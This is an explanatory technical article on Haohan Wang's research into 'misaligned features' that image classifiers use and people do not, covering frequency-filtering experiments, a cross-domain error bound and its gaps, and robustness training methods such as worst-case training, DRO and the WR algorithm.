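# Haohan Wang on human-aligned robustness and misaligned features

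## Why Wang looked for features that people do not use

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. Developers of modern classifiers train a model on examples with known labels instead of writing the labelling rule by hand, and they hold back some of the examples as a test. High accuracy on the held-back examples means that the model has done more than memorise. But those examples come from the same collection as the training data, and a model that labels them well can do much worse on photographs from elsewhere, even ones that look to a person like the same kind of photograph. Researchers call this change of data a distribution shift, from the source distribution the model learns from to the target distribution people use it on.

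Haohan Wang, a machine learning researcher, has argued since his doctoral work that the features a model uses are one cause of these drops. A feature here is any property of an input that helps to predict its label, such as shape, colour or background. In his doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust Machine Learning by Countering Superficial Features* (2021), Wang proposed that models often rely on "superficial features", which correlate with the label in one dataset but which people would not consider useful for the task. A 2022 paper with Zeyi Huang, Hanlin Zhang, Yong Jae Lee and Eric Xing developed this idea into a formal theory and renamed these features "misaligned features". In that paper, a "human-aligned" model is one that uses the features a person would use. This meaning is unrelated to the usual one in AI safety, where "alignment" concerns whether an AI system shares human values.

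Wang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and is now an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. His university profile, *Haohan Wang*, describes a focus on trustworthy machine learning for biology and healthcare, including the genetics of Alzheimer's disease. His group also builds AI agents that analyse genomic data and studies attacks on language models.

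The thesis illustrates the problem with a familiar example, a classifier that has to tell wolves from huskies. Suppose that every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow and no husky does. One possible rule goes by the animal's face and build, another by the snow, and both label every training photograph correctly. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the model parameters θ that give the lowest average error on the training data:

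minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction for example xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ measures the error. Both rules give this formula the same value, so which one the model learns depends on other things, such as the network's design and which pattern is easier to fit. In real data, some huskies look a lot like wolves. If snow in the background helps classify a few of them, a rule that uses both the animal and the background has a lower average error than the rule a person would use. Minimising the error then favours the mixed rule, and the model can misclassify a husky photographed in snow.

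Someone looking through the photographs might notice the snow, but Wang's early experiments concerned features that nobody would find that way.

### Splitting an image by frequency

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) separated the parts of an image that people see easily from the parts they barely see. The computer vision conference CVPR published the paper in 2020, and Wang described the experiments again in the thesis.

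The method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry large shapes and gradual changes of brightness, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry fine detail. The transform turns an n × n image x into an n × n grid of numbers z, each giving the strength and position of one wave, with the broadest waves at the centre of the grid and the finest towards the corners. Wang and colleagues made a low-frequency grid by keeping the numbers within radius r of the centre and setting the rest to zero, and a high-frequency grid by doing the reverse. They then used the inverse transform to turn each grid back into an image. For colour images, they repeated this for each colour channel.

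Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. At r = 12, the circle covers about 44% of the grid. But natural images have most of their energy near the centre, so the low-frequency image looks almost like the original and the high-frequency image looks nearly black.

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary images, then tested it separately on the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of test images. ResNet-18 is a standard convolutional network, which scans an image with small grids of weights called kernels. They show eight cases in which the network labels the original and the high-frequency image correctly but mislabels the low-frequency one. A person would expect the opposite, because the low-frequency image is recognisable and the high-frequency one looks dark.

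The paper gives eight examples of this but no total. In a blog post of the same title, Wang (2020) put the number at about 600 images, which would be 6% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Chance alone would produce some of these. The ordinarily trained network labels 85.6% of the original test images correctly, and random guesses among ten classes would be right for about 856 of those. To reach 600 by luck, the network would also have to mislabel the low-frequency versions of roughly 70% of the images it otherwise gets right. Without knowing that error rate, we can't treat the count as a measure of how often the network depends on fine detail. The eight examples cover seven of the ten classes, so the network isn't giving every dark image the same label. But the authors selected these examples, so they may not be typical.

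Wang and colleagues also repeated the exercise using singular value decomposition, a method engineers often use to remove noise, to divide each image into a main part and a remainder. They found far fewer images with the odd pattern. Lucky guesses should turn up under either division, so the difference is some evidence that the high-frequency part holds more than noise.

### Do the high-frequency features generalise?

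In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained new networks on either the low or the high frequencies of each image and tested them on the complete test images. At r = 12, the network trained on low frequencies scored 75.2%. The network trained on high frequencies reached 98% on its own training images but scored 10.0% on the test images, which is chance for ten classes. They concluded that low frequencies are much more "generalizable".

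The first number supports them, but the second is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues had rescaled the training images to the usual range of pixel values, but the high-frequency network still learned from fine detail alone and was then tested on full images, dominated by broad patterns that its training data lacked. This problem was much milder for the low-frequency network because its training images already resembled the originals. The score of 10.0% could therefore mean that the high-frequency features do not carry over to new images, or only that the network failed on an unfamiliar kind of input. Testing it on high-frequency versions of the test images could distinguish between these explanations.

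Another part of the paper comes closer to that test. Wang and colleagues trained networks on complete images with various techniques and tracked their accuracy on high-frequency versions of held-out images. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, stood out by raising that accuracy well above the ordinary network's. In the blog post, Wang guesses that fine detail has very small pixel values, which the rescaling amplifies. Whatever the mechanism, a network cannot gain accuracy on held-out high-frequency images unless they contain information about the label that also holds outside the training set.

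In the blog post, Wang explicitly denies claiming that networks favor fine detail, and the training curves point the other way. After a single pass through the data, the network could already label about 40% of the training images correctly from their very lowest frequencies (r = 4). This early advantage almost vanished when Wang and his coauthors shuffled the labels at random. They conjecture that people's labels follow the broad shapes in an image, so learning those shapes first reduces the error fastest. The training objective doesn't favor either kind of feature, but the network usually learns the human one first and adds the other later.

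Wang and his colleagues also tested object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. They trained a detector called RetinaNet on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and ran it on 5,000 validation images. They measured mean average precision, which rewards finding the objects and penalises false detections. The detector scored 35.6% on full images, 27.5% on low-frequency images and 10.7% on high-frequency ones (r = 128). The 10.7% is low but well above zero, and the images were new to the detector, so this is probably the better evidence that fine detail generalises within a dataset. The drop from 35.6% to 27.5% is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, small objects become blurred for people too. They gave more weight to 1,684 images in which the detector recognised some objects better without the fine detail, for no reason that a person could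 see. That is odd, but almost any disturbance of an image will improve some scores and lower others.

### Why a held-out test misses them

Wang and colleagues distinguish this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its particular training examples, so its accuracy is high on the training data and lower on held-out data, where those accidents do not recur. They say that high-frequency detail can carry information that people cannot perceive but that holds across the training, validation and test sets.

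If most of the ship pictures in a collection came from one website whose software left a faint trace when it shrank them, a random split would put that trace in both the training and the test images. A model that used the trace would do well on both, so the usual gap between training and test accuracy would not appear. Adding pictures from the same sources would not help, because they would carry the same trace. The failure would show up only on ship pictures from other sources. Wang therefore recommends in the blog post that researchers also report accuracy on low-frequency versions of the test images, which lack at least one suspect signal.

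The blog post is less precise about where such correlations come from, describing them as coincidences that arise because a dataset is finite. But a correlation that arose purely by chance in sampling would mostly disappear in the held-out half, so learning it would be ordinary overfitting. Wang's distinction works only if the correlation comes from how people assembled the dataset, as with the ships.

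If relying on fine detail makes networks fragile, then reducing that reliance in a trained network should make it more robust. Wang and colleagues tested this against adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to cause an error. They had noticed that networks trained to resist these attacks have smoother kernels, meaning that neighbouring weights differ less, and smooth kernels pass on little high-frequency signal. So they smoothed the first-layer kernels of an ordinary network, without retraining it, by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours.

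At ρ = 1, accuracy under a standard attack (projected gradient descent, with each pixel changing by at most 3% of its range) rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. A network trained against attacks from the start did better on both, with 40.3% under attack and 70.7% on clean images. Wang calls the gains from smoothing marginal and concludes that high frequencies are one of several sources of the vulnerability. *Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, 2021) also cites an earlier study that found networks especially sensitive to disturbances at middle to low frequencies. The later layers had learned to work with the original kernels, and an abrupt change to the first layer would hurt them in any case, so the 22-point loss does not measure how much clean accuracy had depended on fine detail.

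### Newer vision models

Larger and more recent models also rely on features that people ignore, although later work describes those features differently. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) examined models trained on ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand classes. For each class, they searched for a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that was enough for the model to recognise it. They found such shortcuts in convolutional networks and also in transformers, a newer design that uses self-attention to relate all parts of an image to each other. The shortcuts can lie anywhere in the spectrum and mostly correspond to textures. Whether a feature that people ignore does damage depends on the images the model is applied to. The shortcuts helped on new test sets that preserved texture and hurt on cartoons, paintings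 and sketches, including ImageNet-Sketch, a collection Haohan Wang had introduced during his doctoral work.

The emphasis on texture is disputed. In earlier studies, convolutional networks shown pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another tended to classify them by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such tests force a choice between conflicting cues. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern designs and training methods reduce this dependence considerably. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. These findings weaken the claim about texture more than the one about frequency, since small local shapes are also fine detail.

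Earlier researchers had argued that self-attention in transformers gradually filters out high frequencies, according to the literature review in *Beyond Compression* (2026), but any such filtering is incomplete. *SMSP* (2026) tested the type of image encoder found in most language models that accept pictures, using illusions in which a busy background obscures a large written character. Only 59.6% of the encoder's high-attention regions fell on the character, and this rose to 73.7% as the researchers removed high frequencies. Larger models and longer training may not help, since both were associated with a poorer match to human perception in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), though that study did not look at frequency in particular.

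The 2019 paper assumed that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with people in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They used a benchmark of distorted images that people had classified after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. They measured error consistency, which is 1 when a model and a person fail on exactly the same images and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. A large OpenCLIP transformer scored 0.28. Blurring the test images, without retraining the model, raised the score to 0.37 and halved the gap to the agreement between one person and another. The blur also strengthened the model's bias toward shape over texture.

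This is good evidence that a capable recent model still uses fine detail that people do not use at a glance. People pick up more fine detail when they look for longer, so what counts as "the features a person would use" depends partly on viewing time. Wolff and colleagues also point out that matching human errors and being accurate on distorted images are competing goals. A model's errors are closest to human errors when its accuracy is roughly human, and models now outperform people on some distortions.

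## The formal argument and where it holds

The frequency experiments suggest that networks use features people ignore, but they don't show how much accuracy a model could lose on new data. Wang, Huang and colleagues proposed an upper bound on that loss in *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features* (2022). Anyone who knows which features are misaligned can compute this bound from the source data alone. The idea is sound for many cases, but the proof needs a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

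### Two rules for the same data

The paper's example is a model that has to tell triangles from circles. Suppose every triangle in the source data is red and every circle is blue, while in the target data either shape can be either colour. Sorting the source data by shape gives the same labels as sorting it by colour. As with the wolves and huskies, ordinary training can produce either rule, but only the shape rule works on the target data.

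Wang and colleagues consider tasks with two labels, 0 and 1. A labelling function is a rule that assigns one of them to every input. The human-aligned function, f_h, is the rule a person would use, and its label counts as correct on both the source and target distributions. The misaligned function, f_m, is a different rule that assigns the same labels as f_h on the source distribution. The paper's assumption A2 is that both functions exist.

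Some theorists had explained failures on new data by supposing that the correct rule changes between distributions. In the thesis, Wang finds this less intuitive, because people agree on what an object is wherever they see it. That seems right for animals and shapes, but less so for tasks where people disagree about the labels. A2 also requires f_m to fit all the source data, so a single training photograph of a wolf on grass would rule out "snow means wolf".

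The data alone don't determine which rule is the human one. If the task were to sort the same pictures, with the same labels, by colour instead of shape, colour would be the human feature and shape the misaligned one. Wang and colleagues write that people decide which rule is f_h, "instead of any statistical properties", and that the problem may have no general solution without prior knowledge. They also don't want every model to use human features. A model that looks for patterns in molecules may be useful because it picks up what people can't see.

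### Which features a rule uses

The active set of a rule f at an input x, written A(f, x), is the smallest set of features that f needs to label x. For a red triangle, the active set of f_h contains only shape, and the active set of f_m contains only colour. The misaligned features of x are those in A(f_m, x). A feature unrelated to the label, such as a shape's random position on a page, is in neither active set.

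The natural way to find out whether a model relies on misaligned features is to change them and see whether its answer changes. This makes sense only if the changes leave the correct label alone. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues describe two ways for the rules to be separable in this sense:

- The rules use different features. In photographs of cats and dogs, f_h might use the foreground and f_m the background.
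- The rules share some features, but those used by f_m can vary only within limits that preserve the human label. Fur texture occupies the same pixels as the animal, so an experimenter may alter the pattern of the fur but may not redraw those pixels at will.

The printed formula for the second condition compares f_h with itself, so any rule satisfies it, but the explanation makes the intention clear. If neither condition holds, a permitted change could replace a dog's body with a dolphin's, and a person might not know what to call the result. Even f_h could then seem to depend on misaligned features, because its answer would rightly change.

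One more assumption, A3, links the model to the two rules. It uses a measure of disagreement between a model θ and a rule f:

d(θ, f, x) = the largest value of |θ(z) − f(z)| over all inputs z that match x on A(f, x)

Since labels are 0 or 1, d is 0 if the model's labels match the rule's on all of those inputs and 1 otherwise. For a red triangle, d(θ, f_h, x) = 0 means the model recognises triangles of any colour. Under A3, if a model labels x correctly and doesn't give every input the same label, then d(θ, f_h, x) × d(θ, f_m, x) = 0. At least one factor must be zero, so the model has learned at least one of the two rules at x.

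### The error bound

Learning theory has standard bounds for a model tested on the distribution it was trained on. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's true error is no larger than its error on the sample plus a margin φ. If there is a finite set of candidate models, Θ, and the n examples are independent draws, the margin is

φ = √((ln |Θ| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound shrinks with more examples and grows with more candidate models, because a larger set is more likely to contain a model that fits the sample by luck. The paper calls the set of conditions behind such bounds A1.

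Theorem 3.1 adds a term for the change of distribution. Under A1 to A3, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + c(θ) + φ

where the source error is the share of source examples that the model gets wrong, and

c(θ) = (1/n) Σ I[θ(x) = y] · r(θ, A(f_m, x))

The sum runs over the source examples. I[θ(x) = y] is 1 when the model labels x correctly and 0 otherwise. The term r is 1 if some change to the misaligned features of x makes the model give the wrong label, and 0 otherwise. So c(θ) is the share of source examples that the model labels correctly but would mislabel after some change to the misaligned features alone.

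Suppose a model trained on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs has a source error of 0.02. It labels 9,800 photographs correctly, and 3,000 of those answers flip when someone swaps the background, so c(θ) = 0.30. With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, φ is √((6.91 + 3.00) / 20,000), or about 0.022. The theorem then bounds the target error at about 0.34, with 95% probability. The actual error may be much lower, and may stay near 0.02 if the target photographs pair animals with backgrounds as the source photographs do.

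A set of 1,000 candidates is tiny compared with the possible settings of a network with a million 32-bit weights, which number about 2 to the power of 32 million. For that network, φ would be about 33, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Wang and colleagues also allow a version of φ based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. This version can be smaller, but c(θ) is still the informative part of the theorem for a modern network.

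They call the theorem "the curse of universal approximation". *Beyond Universal Approximation Theorems* (2025) explains that universal approximation theorems guarantee that neural networks can approximate any continuous function locally. A network flexible enough to represent the human rule can usually represent the misaligned one too, even if nobody has noticed it. The name is more of a warning than a step in the argument, since the proof doesn't use universal approximation. Universal approximation concerns which rules a network can represent, while the rule it learns depends on training.

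### How the proof works

The proof counts errors more strictly than usual. A source example x is a strict failure here if d(θ, f_h, x) = 1, meaning that altering x while keeping the human features fixed can make the model disagree with the human rule. Strict failures include every ordinary mistake, as well as correct answers that would change under such an alteration.

A lemma in the appendix shows that c(θ) counts all of these fragile correct answers. This is easiest to see when every feature belongs to exactly one of the two rules. If the answer changed while the human features stayed fixed, the change must have been in the misaligned features, so r = 1. It follows that

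share of strict failures on the source data ≤ source error + c(θ)

In the cats and dogs example, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. The last step applies the standard bound, so the target error is at most the share of strict failures plus φ. Combining the two inequalities gives the theorem.

### Estimating c(θ)

To estimate c(θ), a researcher changes the misaligned features of each correctly labelled example until one change makes the model wrong or the search ends. Adversarial attacks work in much the same way. It takes less computation to prepare a fixed set of altered images in advance and test the model on those, though Wang and colleagues accept that this may be less accurate. A limited search can only underestimate c(θ), because it can miss flips. If another 500 photographs in the example would flip on backgrounds that nobody tried, the true c(θ) is 0.35 and the reported bound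 is too low.

The harder requirement is knowing f_m, or at least which features it uses. Wang and colleagues call this requirement unavoidable, and point out that researchers usually develop robustness methods with particular misaligned features in mind, such as texture. That helps with features people already suspect. Someone had to discover the kind of fine detail studied in the frequency experiments before anyone could measure how much a model depends on it. Similarly, a low c(θ) for backgrounds is no evidence about whether a model relies on a watermark nobody has suspected.

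The appendix reports two small tests of the estimate. In the first, Wang and colleagues generated data in which half the features determined the label everywhere, a quarter were irrelevant, and a quarter correlated with the label only in the training and validation data. This correlation held in a chosen fraction of the examples, so the test relaxed A2's requirement of perfect agreement. The second test used images of handwritten zeros and ones, and five attack methods altered the test images. In both tests, source error plus c(θ) was often closer to the actual test error than an estimate based on domain divergence, which measures how easily models can tell the two datasets apart.

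These tests show that c(θ) can be informative when the misaligned features are known, but they are favourable cases. The experimenters built the misleading features into the synthetic data themselves, and in the digit test they used the same attack methods to create the test images and to estimate c(θ).

### What the assumptions leave out

The difficulties below come from working through the definitions and the proof. They are analysis, not published criticism.

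A3 excludes a model that needs both cues, such as one that answers "triangle" only when a shape is both triangular and red. This model labels a red triangle correctly, but its answer differs from the shape rule's when only the colour changes, and from the colour rule's when only the shape changes. Both values of d are therefore 1, which violates A3. Yet this model closely resembles the mixed rule that training can favour in the husky and wolf example.

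Read strictly, A3 even excludes the model in the worked example. Suppose the source dogs are outdoors and the cats indoors. If a model uses the background to classify one dog photograph, it must label any animal on that background a dog. If it uses the animal to classify one cat photograph, it must label that cat a cat on any background. It would then have to label a picture of that cat on that dog's background both "dog" and "cat". So if any animal can appear on any background, a model that gets some cats and some dogs right must use a single rule throughout. Its c(θ) would then be either 0 or its entire accuracy, so it could not be 0.30.

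The proof does not need A3 when every feature belongs to exactly one of the two rules, because the lemma then follows directly. The intermediate value of 0.30 is legitimate in that case, and c(θ) also detects the "triangle and red" model, whose answer changes when a red triangle turns blue. A3 matters more when there is an unlisted cue. A model that relies on a watermark can have c(θ) = 0 for backgrounds and still fail when the watermark disappears. A3 assumes this does not happen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real data probably contain more than one source of misaligned features, and they leave that extension to future work.

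A smaller problem is that the formula for the active set doesn't always match its description in words. The formula finds another input that has the same label as x but shares as few feature values with it as possible, and takes the shared features as the active set. This works for the triangles but fails for the rule "exactly one of two switches is on". The inputs (on, off) and (off, on) have the same label and share no values, so the formula gives the empty set, although the label depends on both switches.

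The mismatch is common with continuous features such as brightness, which the paper's set-up allows. Under the rule "brighter than 0.5", the values 0.8 and 0.9 get the same label without being equal, so the active set is again empty. If the active set of f_m is empty, there is nothing to change, so c(θ) is 0 however much the model relies on brightness. The fix is to define the active set as the smallest set of features such that every input matching x on them gets the same label. The lemma's proof already relies on that meaning.

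### The missing link between source and target

The most serious gap is in the last step of the proof. Wang and colleagues count strict failures on source examples and then apply "uniform convergence", the kind of argument behind the standard bound, to reach the target error. But uniform convergence relates a sample to the distribution it came from, and the source examples don't come from the target distribution. Most guarantees in statistical learning assume that training and test examples come from one fixed distribution, as Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*.

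A simple case shows that the theorem can fail as a result. The task is to separate mammals from fish, and each picture has two features, the kind of animal and the background. The source data contain cats on grass and salmon in water, while the target data contain only dolphins. The misaligned rule is "grass means mammal, water means fish". A model that ignores the background and calls cats mammals but both salmon and dolphins fish has a source error of 0. Swapping backgrounds never changes its answers, so c(θ) = 0. With enough examples, φ is close to 0, and so is the bound, yet the model gets every target example wrong. The case satisfies A2 and, under the verbal definition of the active set, A3.

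The model learned about the right feature, the animal, so its error doesn't come from a misaligned feature. Its training data lacked the kind of animal it would be tested on, and a shared human rule can't fix that by itself. Ben David, Lu and colleagues had already proved something similar in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* about covariate shift, the assumption that the inputs change while the labelling rule stays the same. They showed that this assumption is rather weak and that learning across distributions still needs others.

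Requiring the human-relevant features to have the same distribution in source and target would fix this step. Whether an example is a strict failure depends only on those features, so strict failures would then be equally common in both distributions, and the standard bound would apply. Backgrounds, colours and textures could still change freely.

Wang and colleagues introduce an assumption about these features, A4, but only for a second theorem that compares c(θ) with domain divergence. A4 requires every target example to share its human-relevant features with at least one source example. For instance, they explain that a classifier trained on photographs can't be expected to handle sketches of dolphins if none of the photographs show dolphins. A4 is weaker than requiring the source data to cover whole target images. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019)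 describes failures of that fuller coverage as typical of many modern high-dimensional problems.

Adding A4 to the first theorem would not be enough, however, because the frequencies matter as well as the coverage. If one of 10,000 source pictures shows a dolphin, A4 holds and the model's source error rises only to 0.0001, but its error on a target set made up entirely of dolphins is still 1. A workable compromise is to assume that no combination of human-relevant features is more than k times as common in the target as in the source. The target error is then at most k times the original bound. For the cats and dogs, k = 2 would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.68.

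The appendix experiments met the stronger condition by design, so they could not have exposed the gap. In the synthetic data, the features that determined the label had the same distribution in training and testing, and in the digit test the attacks altered images of the same two digits. Outside controlled tests, the condition is more plausible when only the style of the images changes than when the objects change too. ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, has 50 images of each ImageNet class, but a sketch can still leave out or exaggerate the shapes a person would use to recognize the object.

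## What robustness methods can promise

The proof of the error bound needs an extra condition, but the bound suggests training a model to keep its source error low and to keep c(θ) low so that few correct answers depend on misaligned features. Wang and colleagues tried to do both and arrived at methods that other researchers had already developed for other reasons.

### From the bound to training methods

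Let Q(x) be the set of all versions of an example x that differ from it only in their misaligned features. Wang and colleagues start from c(θ) and drop the requirement that the model labels x correctly, which can only make the total larger:

c(θ) ≤ (1/n) Σ (max over z in Q(x) of |θ(z) − y|)

The right-hand side is the share of source examples that the model mislabels in at least one version. If x itself counts as a version, this share is exactly the source error plus c(θ). Lowering it therefore takes care of both terms. A count of errors is hard to minimise directly, so they replace it with a general loss ℓ:

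minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ (max over z in Q(x) of ℓ(θ(z), y))

In worst-case training, the program searches for the background that would most mislead the current model on each picture, then updates the model on the altered picture. Adversarial training is similar but uses a different Q(x), in which every pixel may change, but only slightly. The separability condition applies to both methods, so the alterations must not change the correct label.

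Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so that training concentrates on examples the model finds hard. In Group DRO, someone first sorts the examples into groups, such as dogs outdoors and dogs indoors, and the groups with the highest loss get more weight. Learning from Failure needs no groups. It uses a second model, b, whose training exaggerates whatever it picks up early, and weights each example by

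λ(x) = ℓ(b(x), y) / (ℓ(b(x), y) + ℓ(θ(x), y))

If b has a loss of 2.0 on an indoor dog and the main model has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8.

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues assume that the reweighted distribution contains nothing outside the training distribution. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption A2. If the misaligned rule fits all the source data, it and the aligned rule both have zero loss on every example, and no set of weights can separate them. Reweighting needs data that already include a few examples the misaligned rule gets wrong, whereas worst-case training can create such examples.

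The remaining family adds a penalty. Split the model into an encoder e, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a decoder d, which turns those numbers into a label. A side model s predicts the label from the encoder's output using the misaligned features. The objective is

minimise over d and e: (1/n) Σ [ℓ(d(e(x)), y) − ℓ(s(e(x)), y)]

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the side model fails. If the side model can't recover the label from texture, the decoder probably can't either. The derivation is looser here, because the appendix bounds c(θ) from above by a term that grows with the side model's error, which would be a reason to add the error rather than subtract it. The formula makes more sense as a direct penalty than as a consequence of the theorem.

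These methods build prior knowledge into the design of the side model. Wang published two such methods in 2019, one against reliance on texture and one against reliance on small patches of an image. The side model has to be limited to such features, because one that could also recognise shapes would push the encoder to discard shapes too. Other methods use extra annotations instead. In domain-adversarial networks, the side model predicts which dataset an image came from, and the encoder learns to remove the information that makes this prediction possible.

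### The combined algorithm and its test

Wang and colleagues combine worst-case training with the penalty in an algorithm they call WR. For each training example x with label y, it does the following:

1. Tag x as an original (t = 0).
2. Find the altered version z in Q(x) with the largest loss, and tag it as altered (t = 1).
3. Update the side model to predict the tag from the encoder's output.
4. Update the main model on x, lowering its classification loss while raising the side model's loss.
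5. Do the same for z.

The user sets the balance between the two losses. As printed, the penalty in the last two steps compares the side model's output with the class label y. The side model has learned to predict t, so y is presumably a misprint for t.

They tested WR on nine broad classes built from ImageNet and altered the images with frequency filters of different radii. They reported standard accuracy and a weighted accuracy in which images with unusual textures count for more. They also tested on ImageNet-A, photographs that most ImageNet-trained models get wrong, and on Wang's own ImageNet-Sketch. The strongest competing method was AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly distorted copies of each image.

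| Method | Standard | Weighted | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 41.1 | 61.40 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 91.7 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 64.38 |
| Worst-case training alone | 92.5 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 43.0 | 63.83 |
| Regularisation alone | 93.1 | 92.2 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 64.45 |
| WR | 93.3 | 92.0 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 64.53 |

WR has the highest average, but it leads regularisation alone by only 0.08 points. Each method has one reported number per measure, with no spread over repeated runs, so a different random seed might well reverse the order. The ranking also depends on which measures are averaged. Standard and weighted accuracy both use images similar to the training data. Averaging only ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch puts AugMix at 36.45 and WR at 36.40.

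The gain over ordinary training is more convincing, averaging about three points with an improvement on every measure. But regularisation alone achieves nearly all of that gain, so there is little evidence that the combination helps. WR also still misclassifies more than half of the sketches, even though they contain very little fine photographic detail and are therefore a favourable test for a method that discourages reliance on it.

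In *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) discuss the DomainBed benchmark, on which new robustness methods failed to beat ordinary training once researchers tried a wide range of settings for each. They considered this conclusion too pessimistic and pointed to a later benchmark, OOD-bench, which separates changes in style from changes in correlations. Only a couple of methods beat ordinary training on each type of change, and the best method was different for each.

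Their own method, W2D, selects the hardest examples in each batch and then hides the encoder outputs that help most in classifying them. It was the only method in their comparison that beat ordinary training on both types of shift. On two of the seven datasets, however, they followed the benchmark's practice of using data from the test distribution to choose models. A developer who doesn't know the target distribution would not have that data.

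### Whether a method can forgo prior knowledge

Wang and colleagues say that the problem may have no general solution without prior knowledge, and right afterward they say that their own method "forgoes the requirement of prior knowledge". The two statements are consistent only if the second means that users don't have to list the misaligned features of their own dataset.

Choosing Q(x) still requires this knowledge. Wang and coauthors fill it with frequency-filtered images, which assumes that a picture keeps its label when it loses fine detail. That assumption rests on their 2019 experiments and is reasonable for cats and ships. Filtering doesn't help with the wolves and huskies, because the snow stays white. To tell linen from cotton, a person would look at the weave, which is fine detail, so the same filters would train the model away from the right feature.

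Other methods that need no list also make assumptions. Learning from Failure assumes that models learn the misaligned features early. In the frequency experiments, though, networks learned broad shapes first and fine detail later, so the second model could exaggerate the human features. The feature-hiding step in W2D assumes that learning all the predictive features is better than relying on the strongest ones. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) proposes using the model's uncertainty to find where it relies too much on unwanted features.

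Some methods also need labels beyond those used in training. Just Train Twice trains a model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again, all without group labels. But *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists it among the methods that need group labels for validation. Without them, a developer would tend to choose the extra weight that works best for the majority of images, where the misaligned rule still gives the right answer.

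Delzer and Bender (2026) make the most relevant recent comparison in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small datasets with a very strong unwanted correlation and kept that correlation in the validation data, as would usually happen in practice. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automatic tool. The tool clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the model, and it worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. The validation data also had too few minority examples for reliable tuning.

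Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the only method in the study that did not require group labels, improved generalisation most consistently. It generates altered images that flip the model's decision and adds them to the training data. The result is encouraging, although Bender had helped to develop the method. The method still needs human knowledge, because someone or something has to decide whether each alteration changed the correct label.

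### Several unwanted features at once

The bound covers a single misaligned rule, and much of the later work has a similar limit. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) gives each example one unwanted attribute with two possible values, and Delzer and Bender also treated one unwanted feature at a time.

The clearest test with several misaligned features is an older one, from *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021). It used a set of digit images in which seven other properties, such as background colour and texture, each matched the digit 70% of the time. In the test images, these properties carried no information about the digit. Ordinary training scored 42.0%. Group DRO, which was given information about one of the seven properties in each run, averaged 27.2%. Learning from Failure, which was given no information about any of them,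 scored 56.6%.

The order was different on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the only labelled unwanted feature was gender. Group DRO scored 88.5%, ordinary training 80.3% and Learning from Failure 77.8%. So the labels helped a lot when they covered the main problem. On the digits, Group DRO relied less on the labelled property but still relied heavily on the others.

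When Shrestha and colleagues supplied labels for all seven properties, every method that used them still did worse than ordinary training. Seven properties with ten values each have ten million combinations, so most groups would be empty or nearly empty. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes the same problem in newer group-based methods, and argues that generating altered images avoids it because they can fill the small groups. That seems right in principle, provided the generator finds all the features that matter.

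### Getting the knowledge from people or from other models

Wang has worked on two ways to supply the missing knowledge. *Robustar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that lets people mark misleading pixels. The user loads a trained model and some test images, and the program estimates which training images contributed most to each mistake. It also shows which parts of an image the model responds to. The user then brushes out the irrelevant pixels or lets a segmentation model select the background. Training continues on pairs of images, each made up of an original and a copy with random noise in place of the marked pixels. The model is penalized if its outputs for the two differ.

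Chen and colleagues recommend test images from an independent collection instead of a held-out split. They acknowledge that checking every training image could be unrealistic, and that the segmentation model doesn't always save much effort on X-rays. They report no accuracy results for the tool itself. A brush is well suited to removing snow or a watermark, but it can't remove a faint trace spread across the whole animal, because the same pixels also show the animal's shape and the user may not see the trace.

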